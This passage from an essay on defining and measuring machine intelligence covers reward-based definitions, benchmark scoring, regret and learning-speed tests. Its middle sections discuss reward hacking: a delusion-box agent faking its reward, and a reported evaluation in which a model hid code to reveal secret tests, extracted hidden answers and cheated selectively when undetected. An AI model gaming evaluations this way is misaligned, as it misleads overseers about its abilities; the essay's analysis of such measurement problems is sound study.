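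This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. At the end of the trip, the designer could give a reward equal to the lower of the two scores. The balanced plan would then receive 4 and the others 0. More generally, if someone's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a single number can represent them, however many objectives they involve. The exceptions are goals that violate the conditions, such as the energy limit.

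Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards make an agent more adaptable. If energy becomes more expensive, a taxi trained on a fixed mixture of speed and energy use will keep following the old compromise until it relearns its policy. A taxi that has learned about each objective separately can change the compromise at once. The designer could instead include the energy price in what the taxi observes and train it with many different prices, but would have to anticipate the change.

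They consider the reply that an agent with one reward might develop several internal rewards of its own. They don't rule this out, but argue that designing the separate rewards directly is more practical, and usually easier than finding one reward that includes everything of interest. That seems right as engineering advice, but it doesn't show that a definition of intelligence needs several rewards. An agent with separate objectives still has to choose one action at a time, and a tester can score the result with one number.

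Vamplew and colleagues' other concern is safety. They compare Silver and colleagues' pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues paperclips at the expense of everything else. They argue that even if one reward were enough for general intelligence, it wouldn't be enough for an AI that acts according to human values. This argument doesn't settle whether the pebble collector would be intelligent.

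### Marshmallows

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) makes three objections to defining intelligence as maximising reward. He discusses Legg and Hutter's definition separately, under adaptation to environments, but the objections would also apply to their measure, Υ, if they succeeded.

Chen first argues that the definition overvalues greedy agents. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children could have a treat immediately or get more by waiting. People tend to regard waiting as the more intelligent choice, but Chen says a greedy agent would always count as more intelligent under the definition because it maximises its reward at every stage.

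An agent that maximises total reward will pass up a reward now if waiting earns more, so calling it greedy confuses the next reward with total reward. A child who waits for two marshmallows scores 2, while a child who eats one now scores 1. Eating the first marshmallow scores higher only if the tester stops counting too soon or discounts later reward heavily. For the same reason, climbing scores higher than resting in Legg and Hutter's playground slide example.

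Chen anticipates this answer. He argues that a tester who waits for the outcome can't tell whether the child foresaw the larger reward or waited by mistake. He compares this to trusting an investment adviser with steady short-term returns more than one whose results swing widely. The objection is fair for a single trial, but Υ uses average reward over many environments, and a child who waited for no reason would also wait when waiting earned nothing. Luck would therefore have little effect on the average. Even a long series of tests, though, would show only how the child behaves, not what it was thinking.

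Chen's second objection, that people value the same reward differently, is more serious. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for more of them. Υ assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward, which a programmer can arrange for a machine but a tester can't guarantee for a person. A low score may therefore reflect indifference instead of inability. Testers can reduce the problem by offering something nearly everyone wants, such as money, but people don't all want money equally.

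Chen's third objection is that human and machine rewards are not comparable. In a puzzle game, a program may play only for points, while a person gives up some points to enjoy the game more. Comparing internal rewards is no easier, because one can read a program's reward from its records but can't measure a person's satisfaction that way. He is right about internal rewards, but Υ doesn't use them. It gives every agent the same external reward, so the scores are in the same units and the remaining problem is again motivation. Chen accepts that one could assume everyone pursues the external reward, which would make the comparison fair. In practice, that assumption is much safer for two programs than for a program and a person.

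### An agent that reaches its own reward

Even when a reward could express a goal perfectly, the designer may write down a different reward. Chen imagines an AI that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, so it soils clean ones to wash them again. The designer wanted clean clothes but rewarded washing. Rewarding the number of clean clothes in the cupboard would remove this incentive, though the agent might then buy new clothes or stop anyone from wearing the old ones.

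An agent could also interfere with the reward itself. Legg and Hutter placed reward in the environment because an agent that controlled its own reward would make the score meaningless. They suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs. But the agent acts on the environment, so in some environments it may still be able to affect whatever produces the reward.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this possibility by giving agents modelled closely on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets them change their own inputs as they like. A reinforcement learning agent values only its inputs, so if it could replace them with inputs that signal the maximum reward, it would do so regardless of the effect on the outside world (LessWrong, *Delusion box*).

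In the Two Coins Game, an agent that could control its reward input could score higher by doing so than by playing. If each coin lands heads 80% of the time, always guessing two heads earns an average of 0.64 a round, or about 640 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that spent ten of those rounds, with no reward, building a device to fix its reward input at 1 would collect 990. Scaling all the rewards down to fit Legg and Hutter's limit wouldn't change which agent scores higher.

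The tester could ignore the false rewards and count only the money that the coins actually paid, in which case the agent with the device would score 0. But the agent would then no longer be maximising the number that the tester uses to judge it, and the score would not be total reward in Legg and Hutter's sense, which is the reward the agent receives.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as unable to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually resorts to hijacking its reward. This conclusion assumes that the environment offers a way to do so. In a sealed game, AIXI could earn reward only by playing, but in the physical world, any device that delivers reward is an object that a sufficiently capable agent might reach.

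### Three scores for one model

A recent evaluation shows how much depends on whether exploits count. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. The set had more than 100 tasks that would take a person between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the results to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. This "horizon" is unrelated to how far ahead an agent counts rewards.

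METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as expected. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests of its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts:

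| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It believes, based partly on other benchmark results that OpenAI shared, that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing systems. It also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

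The automatic score was supposed to represent a goal, but the model found ways to raise the score without achieving the goal. This is similar to the delusion box problem, although the time horizon is not a total reward and the model exploited weaknesses in the tests instead of altering its own inputs.

### Whether exploiting a reward is intelligent

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, reward gained by exploiting a flawed reward signal counts as much as any other reward. If an environment rewards an agent for extracting the answer, doing so counts as success. The formula has no term for what the tester intended, so it cannot distinguish an exploit from a solution.

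Finding hidden source code can take real skill, and people often admire someone who notices a loophole that everyone else has missed. So one can say that the model was intelligent but pursued the wrong goal, and blame the person who designed the test. This keeps intelligence separate from obedience, as Legg and Hutter's definition does. On this view, the laundry agent would also be intelligent.

If an agent can earn the reward without doing the intended task, its score no longer indicates how well it can do that task. A model that extracts the answer to a forty-hour programming problem has shown only that it can extract answers, which may take ten minutes. Reporting the result as a forty-hour success would mislead anyone who needs a model to do forty hours of programming.

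METR's usual method deals with this by scoring cheating as zero. In terms of the reward hypothesis, this replaces a reward for passing the tests with a reward for passing them by permitted means. A number can express that goal as long as somebody can tell which means the agent used, but an exploit that nobody notices still counts as a success. Deciding what to permit also requires human judgement about what a task is for, which Legg and Hutter hoped to exclude from their measure.

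Adding up results from many environments doesn't solve the problem either. Some environments reward exploits, and others detect and punish them, so the highest score goes to an agent that can tell the two apart and cheats only when it will get away with it. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. That ability would raise an agent's Υ score, as would any other ability that increases its total reward.

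## Total reward as a score

Even when an agent earns its reward honestly, its score depends on when the tester starts and stops counting. Take Legg and Hutter's two imaginary agents again: the settler, which earns 0.9 in every cycle, and the experimenter, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and earns 1.0 after that. There are several reasonable ways to score them:

| What the tester counts | Settler | Experimenter |
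|---|---|---|
| Total over 100 cycles | 90 | 36 |
| Total over 640 cycles | 576 | 576 |
| Total over 1,000 cycles | 900 | 936 |
| Average after cycle 80 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Improvement after cycle 80 | 0 | 0.8 |

The experimenter earns 0.7 less reward per cycle than the settler while it experiments, which leaves it 56 behind. It then earns only 0.1 more per cycle than the settler, so it needs another 560 cycles to catch up.

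Discounting still requires the choice, because we have to pick γ. The two agents tie when γ is about 0.9983, an effective horizon of about 600 cycles, and it's hard to see what fact about intelligence could favour a value above or below that.

A tester could also report the total as a function of time instead of picking a horizon. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a test of this kind by a researcher called Smith. The agent works through a series of problems and can submit as many answers to each as it likes. When it moves on, the score for its last answer goes into its running total. The curve contains more information than a single number, but it doesn't always rank the agents. The settler's and experimenter's curves cross at cycle 640, so the tester still has to decide whether the totals before or after that cycle matter more.

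### Leaving out the learning

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, propose ignoring the reward that an agent earns while it learns. The agent has a fixed amount of time and decides when to switch, irreversibly, from learning to evaluation. The environment then restarts, and the score is the average reward over the attempts that the agent completes after switching. If each cycle counts as an attempt and the agents have 100 cycles, the experimenter can switch after 80 and score 1.0 against the settler's 0.9, even though the settler earns more total reward over the 100 cycles.

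Their reason is that counting every attempt penalises an agent for trying things out, so it may play too safely, learn too little and look less intelligent than it is. Scoring improvement instead would encourage agents to do badly on purpose at the start. The two phases also let very different agents take the same test. A program that reasons but doesn't learn can switch to the second phase immediately, while one that evolves its policy can spend most of its time on failed attempts.

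The drawback is that the score no longer reflects how long an agent takes to learn or what damage it does in the process. An agent that needs 10 cycles to learn a task gets the same score as one that needs 80, if both finish in time. Anything an agent breaks while learning doesn't affect its score either, because the environment then starts afresh. Ignoring these differences is reasonable for a board game but less so for driving.

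Computing time raises a similar problem. Legg and Hutter's formula ignores it, but a practical test can't wait indefinitely for an agent to act. One could divide an agent's reward by the time it uses, but Schaul and colleagues point out that "hyperactive" agents would exploit this. An agent that acts at random and collects 0.01 in a microsecond earns 10,000 a second, while one that thinks for a second and collects 0.9 earns only 0.9 a second. They prefer to give every agent the same time limit and average its reward over attempts instead of adding it up, so that an agent gains nothing by making a huge number of hasty, poor attempts.

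### Putting environments on one scale

A test with several environments also has to combine their scores. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, but scores in real games can range from single digits to millions. If these scores were added up, the game with the largest numbers would determine the result.

Researchers who test programs on video games often use human-normalised scores. They subtract the score of an agent that acts at random, then divide by the difference between a person's score and the random agent's. A result of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means as good as the person. Suppose that a program plays three games in which random play scores nothing:

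| Game | Person's score | Program's score | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Second | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |
| Third | 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 |

The program looks more than three times as good as a person by the mean of its normalised scores (3.47), but only a fifth as good by the median (0.2). The first game provides 96% of the sum behind the mean, so the program could score zero in the other two games and still have a mean of 3.33. The median can be too insensitive to individual scores. It would still be 0.2 if the program's score in the first game fell from 10 to 0.2, or if its score in the third fell to zero.

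The mean also depends on whose score is used as the human level. If an expert scored 50 in the first game, the same program's normalised score there would drop from 10 to 2 and its mean from 3.47 to 0.8, below human level.

Capping each result at 1 gives a mean of 0.47 and stops one game from dominating. Υ has a cap of this kind, so success in one environment cannot add more than that environment's weight. But a cap at human level hides any difference between two programs that are both better than people. For a test meant to cover agents from very simple to superhuman, the best possible reward would be a more suitable limit, if the tester could work it out.

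### Random programs as environments

K is incomputable, so a test based on Υ has to do without it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) avoid calculating complexity. They generate random bits until they have a complete program, use the program as an environment, and record the reward an agent collects in it. The agent's Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, is its average reward over many programs. Estimating an average from a random sample is known as the Monte Carlo method.

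Weights are unnecessary because short programs, and therefore simple environments, already come up more often. The C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo that asks people to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j, requires calculating complexity. Legg and Veness report that this calculation took more than two trillion program runs for a single program of 15 symbols. They skip it in their own test, so they know the length of one program for each environment but not how complex the environment is.

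Legg and Veness write the environments in BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, and add a ninth that produces a random value. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and runs for at most 1,000 steps. Its first output is the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and its second is the observation. They discard programs that run too long and those that never read an input or write an output. As on Alexander and Hutter's later symmetric machines, the first bit of each program determines whether its rewards are reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

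Legg and Veness counted reward without discounting, over trials of a fixed length. They couldn't enforce the definition's requirement that an environment's rewards add up to at most 1, because there is no practical way to tell which programs meet it. Discounting would have given the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has learned the most.

Their main experiment compared six kinds of agent, with 10,000 sampled programs for each except the last, which was too slow for so many. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

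1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which usually repeats the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate as well.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation to AIXI that learns a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures.

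This is the order Legg and Veness expected. In shorter trials all the learners' scores fell, and their order stayed the same except that MC-AIXI lost its lead. MC-AIXI starts slowly because it learns a complicated model. Attempts to modify it to do equally well in short trials failed. It is therefore a real counterpart to the experimenter, and a tester who ran only short trials would have judged it a worse agent.

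They also varied MC-AIXI's abilities separately. Simulating more futures before each action consistently raised its AIQ. Letting it learn larger models appeared to help only up to a point, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Trials longer than the 50,000 cycles used might have shown a further benefit.

The experiment shows that a test close to the definition can be built and can rank simple learning algorithms sensibly. It goes further than Legg and Hutter's informal ranking because Legg and Veness actually ran the agents. But they judged the test by whether it confirmed their expectations, and they tuned most of the agents to do as well as possible on the test itself. They tested neither people nor specialised programs such as Deep Blue, so the experiment doesn't show whether AIQ would rank very different kinds of agent correctly.

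The sample is also narrower than "all computable environments" suggests. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five weren't very interesting. The limit of 1,000 steps also excludes any environment that needs a lot of computing, such as chess against a strong opponent. Changing the number of symbols on the tape or the order of the outputs made little difference. But these are small changes to a single reference machine, and Legg and Veness accept that other machines would have to be tested.

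### A test that can stop at any time

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a test for any agent, fast or slow, whether an ape, a person or a program. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any point and still get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

They argue that sampling environments by Legg and Hutter's weights would waste most of the testing time. An environment with a complexity of 1 bit would come up half the time, and the 16 or so environments of up to 4 bits would have about 95% of the weight. Ruling out repeats would help little, since the tester would then work through the environments roughly from the simplest upwards. (Legg and Veness's sample was less lopsided, because a language has many more long programs than short ones, and programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant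 share.)

Choosing complex environments isn't enough to make a test hard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment with two actions in which only one sequence of actions leads to anything complicated. If the sequence has 20 steps, an agent acting at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The environment has a long program, but nearly every agent will experience it as simple.

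They therefore require each environment to be balanced, so that acting at random earns zero reward on average, and sensitive to what the agent does. An agent may go through the wrong door and never be able to return, but its actions on the other side must still affect its reward. This excludes environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, from which a tester would learn nothing. It also excludes the "hell" that Leike and Hutter later used against AIXI, where the reward is 0 for ever. The sensitivity condition makes testing more efficient, but some real mistakes do lead to dead ends, and a test without dead ends can't measure how well an agent avoids them.

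The anytime test also adapts its difficulty to the agent, so that a weak agent doesn't spend its time on hopeless tasks or a strong one on trivial ones. Complex environments count for more than they do in Υ. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think this weighting is right, because they doubt that an agent that solves every environment up to 20 bits of complexity and none beyond is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. But it means that the result isn't an estimate of Υ, so one agent could correctly score higher than another on the anytime test and lower on Legg and Hutter's measure.

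### People against Q-learning

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2011) gave a simplified version of the test to 20 students and staff from a university department and to a standard Q-learning program.

The player moves between coloured cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move between the same cells in a repeating pattern. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. The player can see everything but isn't told which character is which, and can't tell from their symbols. Each test had seven exercises, from 3 cells and 20 moves to 9 cells and 80 moves, with 350 moves in total. The score for an exercise was the average reward per move, between −1 and 1, including moves made while the player was still working out the pattern.

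| | Q-learning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Standard deviation | 0.122 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.44 | −0.26 |

The Q-learning program did slightly better than the people, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Both did worse when the patterns were more complex, which suggests that the test measured something real within each group. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that their test wasn't general enough to reflect the real difference between the program and people.

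The comparison had other weaknesses. Twenty people is a small sample, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the two are equal. The program also had an advantage, because Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had tuned its two main settings on similar environments, running 1,000 sessions for each of 400 combinations and keeping the best. The best discount factor was 0.35, which gives an effective horizon of about a move and a half. If looking so little ahead works best for the program, the exercises probably don't require much planning.

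Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubt that longer or harder exercises would have favoured people, because the participants already found some patterns very difficult and Q-learning benefits from long practice. They blame the choice of environments. Weighting environments by simplicity produces mostly simple patterns and allows little rich interaction, even in environments with high complexity, and people couldn't make much use of their knowledge or social skills. Legg and Veness suggest a similar explanation, that algorithms are well suited to environments with a simple random structure.

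A defender of Υ could instead accept the result as unexpected but correct, since Legg and Hutter themselves weren't sure that a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms. The experiment can't settle the matter, because its simplified test didn't draw environments from all computable ones. But if a measure must agree with our judgement that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, then that judgement is the real standard. If we trust the measure over the judgement, we can't count the sensible ranking that Legg and Veness found as evidence for the measure.

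Researchers looking for better environments later tried tests that put an agent among others. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) placed several reinforcement learning algorithms together in cooperative and competitive settings to study how the other agents' intelligence affects such a test.

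### Sampling games

Schaul and colleagues suggest using games as the environments. Games usually have a natural score, and most let a beginner make some progress while leaving room for an expert to do much better. They also test many abilities. A chess player can see the whole board, while a Battleships player has to remember earlier shots and guess where the remaining ships are.

The tester would generate games at random from a game description language, a formal language for writing rules. Shorter descriptions would come up more often, as in AIQ, but Schaul and colleagues also count running time towards a game's complexity. They add the logarithm of the running time to the length of the description, so a game that takes a thousand times as long to run counts as about ten bits more complex. If the game has a computer opponent, the opponent's program also counts towards the length, which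 makes games against stronger opponents more complex.

The language used to describe games strongly affects which games a tester draws. The rules of tic-tac-toe take two pages in the language of Stanford's General Game Playing Competition and six lines in Ludi, a language designed for board games. A tester would therefore draw tic-tac-toe far more often from Ludi. The choice of reference machine creates the same problem, but here the bias is easier to see and people can choose it deliberately.

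Schaul and colleagues argue that even if most random games are pointless, the ranking hardly changes. Every agent will fail at the impossible games and every reasonably intelligent agent will master the trivial ones, so the order depends on the interesting games. That is right for a large enough sample, but the pointless games still shrink the differences between agents' average scores. If 90 games out of 100 are pointless and one agent beats another by an average of 0.5 in the other 10, its lead in the overall average is only 0.05, and the tester needs many more games to distinguish that lead from luck.

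Their paper proposes a test and reports no results for any agent. The test could show how well an agent copes with unfamiliar games of the kind the language can describe. It would be evidence about Υ only to the extent that those games resemble computable environments in general, but Schaul and colleagues chose games because they are more meaningful to people than most environments are. More recently, *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes a scalable, open-ended evaluation of general intelligence that uses human games.

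### Generated environments for language models

Language models have since made whole environments cheap to produce. In *AUTOENV* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a model turns a theme into a description of goals, rules and rewards. Coding agents then write the program and repair it until it runs, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed all the checks, and Zhang and colleagues selected 36 of these for their test set.

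They score each model by normalised reward, meaning the reward it collects divided by an estimate of the most that anyone could collect. This avoids the need for a human baseline. But the estimate can be too low, so a model that finds an unexpectedly good strategy can score over 100%. Half of the environments reward only final success, and the other half let rewards build up along the way. The seven models had the following scores, as percentages:

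| Model | Final success only | Accumulating rewards | All 36 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 61.2 | 36.3 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5 | 56.3 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 45.1 | 36.3 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.9 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0 | 16.0 | 12.0 |

Most of the difference between the top six models comes from the environments that reward only final success, where their scores range from 31% to 61%. In environments with accumulating rewards, all six score between 31% and 38%, and GPT-5 is slightly ahead of o3. If these environments made up more than about 83% of the set instead of half, GPT-5 would have the highest overall score. Giving all 36 environments equal weight therefore affects which model ranks first, even though it seems neutral.

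The selection of environments also influenced the results. As one check, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini and the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, and discarded any environment in which GPT-4o mini consistently earned more reward. This is a sensible way to remove environments where reward is close to random, but it accounts for part of DeepSeek-V3.1's lead over GPT-4o mini. They also removed environments that were too easy or too hard. An easier selection would have produced higher scores from the same models, so the top score of 49% doesn't mean that the best model had about half of some total amount of intelligence. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

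Eight of the environments reverse the usual meaning of words, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Zhang and colleagues expected these to be harder, because a model has to learn from what happens instead of relying on what it has read. But the average score was higher there, at 41% compared with 35% in the ordinary environments. To find out why, they reversed the wording of ordinary environments without changing the rules, and performance fell by 69%. The reversed environments in the set were probably simpler in other ways, which hid the effect of misleading words in the averages.

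Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that improve an agent over repeated attempts by rewriting its instructions or its code. On a subset of six environments, the best single method raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 35% to 43%. On all 36 environments, the best single method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's average by only 3 points, to 42%. They conclude that no fixed method of learning works well across very different environments. The two experiments used different models, which weakens the comparison, but the results for individual environments also support the conclusion, since a method that helped in one sometimes did nothing or made things worse in another. Choosing the best of four methods for each environment would have raised Gemini's average to 48%, but this requires knowing the results in advance.

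AutoEnv is a much better test of current AI systems than AIQ, because it uses tasks that a language model can read about and act on. But it is further from universal intelligence, because people and language models came up with the themes for its environments, the agent receives written instructions, and a typical attempt lasts about 26 actions. A high score would show that a model can quickly work out and use the rules of a small invented world, but not how it would do with raw signals and no instructions, as Legg and Hutter's definition requires, or over the tens of thousands of cycles that MC-AIXI needed to overtake simpler agents.

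## Learning speed as a score

Two programs can be equally good at a game by the end of a test, even though one needed ten times as much practice. Many people would call the quicker learner more intelligent, and Chen lists learning efficiency as a candidate definition of intelligence alongside reward maximisation. The two definitions are related, because one standard measure of learning speed is total reward in another form.

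Researchers use the term sample efficiency for how little interaction with an environment an agent needs to reach a given performance. They have several ways of putting a number on learning speed:

- Steps to a threshold: how many steps the agent takes before its reward per step first reaches a chosen level.
- Area under the learning curve: the curve plots performance against time, so an agent that improves early has a larger area under its curve.
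- Regret: the reward the agent has missed, compared with the best possible policy over the same period.
- Sample complexity: the number of steps on which the agent is clearly worse than optimal. The tester decides how large a shortfall counts as clear.

### Regret and total reward

Regret comes from a subtraction:

regret = best possible total − total reward

The best possible total reward depends on the environment and the length of the period, and is the same for every agent. The agent with the least regret over a fixed period therefore also has the most reward.

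The settler (0.9 in every cycle) and the experimenter (0.2 on average for 80 cycles, then 1.0) show how the measures compare. Suppose that the best policy earns 1.0 in every cycle:

| Measure | Settler | Experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward after 100 cycles | 90 | 36 |
| Regret after 100 cycles | 10 | 64 |
| Total reward after 1,000 cycles | 900 | 936 |
| Regret after 1,000 cycles | 100 | 64 |
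| First cycle at 0.85 or more | 1 | 81 |
| First cycle at 0.95 or more | Never | 81 |
| Cycles more than 0.05 below the best, out of 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Cycles more than 0.15 below the best, out of 1,000 | 0 | 80 |

The settler does better than the experimenter on both regret and total reward after 100 cycles, but worse on both after 1,000. Switching to regret therefore still requires choosing a horizon.

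Ranking agents by which reaches a threshold first can give a different winner from both. The settler reaches 0.85 first, so it wins at that threshold even in a test of a million cycles, where it would miss 100,000 in reward and the experimenter only 64. With a threshold of 0.95, the experimenter wins even if the test stops after 100 cycles, when it is 54 behind in total reward. A threshold makes sense if the tester needs a particular standard, as a driving examiner does. Otherwise, the choice of threshold can decide which agent wins.

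Universal intelligence (Υ) can also be written as the weighted sum of the best possible totals minus the weighted sum of the agent's regrets, so the agent with the highest Υ has the lowest weighted regret. Learning quickly therefore already raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, at least in environments where slow learning reduces total reward. AIXI has the lowest weighted regret of any agent, but its regret is not zero, because no single agent can choose correctly between two unmarked doors in every environment.

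Regret also shows how the shortfall grows. The settler's regret rises by 0.1 every cycle, while the experimenter's stops at 64. An agent whose regret grew with the square root of time might have missed 10 units of reward after 100 cycles and 100 after 10,000. Its average loss per cycle would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.01 and would keep falling towards zero. The growth of regret therefore distinguishes agents that eventually perform almost as well as possible from agents that never do, without requiring a choice of horizon. But the better agent may take a long time to pull ahead, since one whose regret levelled off at a million would overtake the settler only after ten million cycles.

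To calculate regret, the tester also has to know how well the best policy would do. This is easy in the Two Coins Game with coins that land heads 80% of the time, where the best policy earns an average of 0.64 a round. A player who guesses 1 for ten rounds and then switches to 2 has an expected regret of 3.20, and one who never switches has an expected regret of 320 after 1,000 rounds. In most interesting environments nobody knows the best policy, so testers estimate how well it would do or compare the agent with a person instead.

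### Curves and mistakes

If a learning curve shows the reward an agent earns while it learns, the area under it is total reward. But researchers often interrupt the learning to test the agent without its exploratory actions, and plot the test scores instead. Suppose the experimenting agent has worked out the best policy by cycle 40 but keeps experimenting until cycle 80. It would score 0.2 on tests up to cycle 40 and 1.0 afterwards, so the area over 100 cycles would be 68, although the agent earned only 36. The area then reflects how early the agent learned the best policy, whether or not it followed it.

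Sample complexity counts all clear mistakes equally, however much reward they lose. It also depends on the choice of tolerance, much as steps to a threshold depends on the choice of threshold. The settler in the table makes a mistake in every cycle if the tolerance is 0.05 and in none if it is 0.15. Unlike steps to a threshold, sample complexity keeps counting after the agent first does well. If an agent reaches 0.95 in cycle 10 and then forgets what it learned, its later mistakes raise its sample complexity but don't change its steps to the threshold.

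The formal definition of sample complexity, from Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis, compares the agent's expected future reward with the best still possible from its current situation. An agent that walks through the wrong door and cannot go back makes one mistake. Every later action is as good as any other, so it makes no more mistakes, and its sample complexity could be very low. Its regret keeps growing, though, because a better choice would have led to plentiful reward. Regret is therefore the better measure for tasks with irreversible damage.

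### Two hours of Atari

The best-known test of sample efficiency in reinforcement learning was Atari 100k. DeepMind's DQN, which made Atari video games a standard test in 2015, had practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days. The human tester it was compared with had practised for about two hours. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues gave programs 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the programs had nearly two hours of play per game, roughly the same as the human tester.

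This test fixes the number of steps and compares performance, usually as a human-normalised score, whereas the threshold measure fixes a performance and counts the steps. Kaiser and colleagues' program was far below human level in most games. EfficientZero passed human level in 2021, with a mean score of 1.94 and a median of 1.09, and its successor, EfficientZero V2, scored 2.43 and 1.29 in 2024. Average scores at or above human level are therefore no longer remarkable on this test, although programs still do worse than the human player in some games.

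Equal practice time did not make the comparison entirely fair. The programs began each game knowing nothing about the world, whereas the person already knew that ladders are for climbing and that falling is bad. But the programs could replay each moment of their two hours many times, and their designers had years to adjust them to the same 26 games.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests learning speed on games the player has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, released it in March 2026. Its co-founder François Chollet had argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this efficiency by counting actions.

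The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide and fall. Each game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

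To exclude success by luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though opening levels can be easier. Random play wins the first level of one public game once in 355 attempts. The designers made 25 games public as a demonstration and kept another 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and deliberately different from the public ones, so that practising on the public set should help as little as possible.

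Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed on first contact. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### How the score works

Action efficiency is the number of actions a player needs to solve a game it meets for the first time. Actions used to find out how the game works count the same as actions used to win it, but thinking time doesn't count. This is a steps-to-threshold measure in which the threshold is the end of a level.

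Suppose that the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a. The agent's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and a level it doesn't complete scores 0. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. If the agent completes the first k of n levels, its score for the game is

E = min[(1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + … + n)]

The final score, which the foundation calls Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), is the average of E over all the games. Because of the squaring, an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

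Here is an invented game of five levels, in which the agent fails the last:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 10 | 1.32 |
| 4 | 4/15 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5/15 | 50 | Not completed | 0 |

The weighted average is 48%. Completing four levels out of five limits the score for the game to 10/15, or 67%, so the limit has no effect here. It matters for an agent that is very fast on the early levels and fails the last ones. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its equation squares 1.15, which gives 132%. With the lower maximum, the agent in the example would score 45%.)

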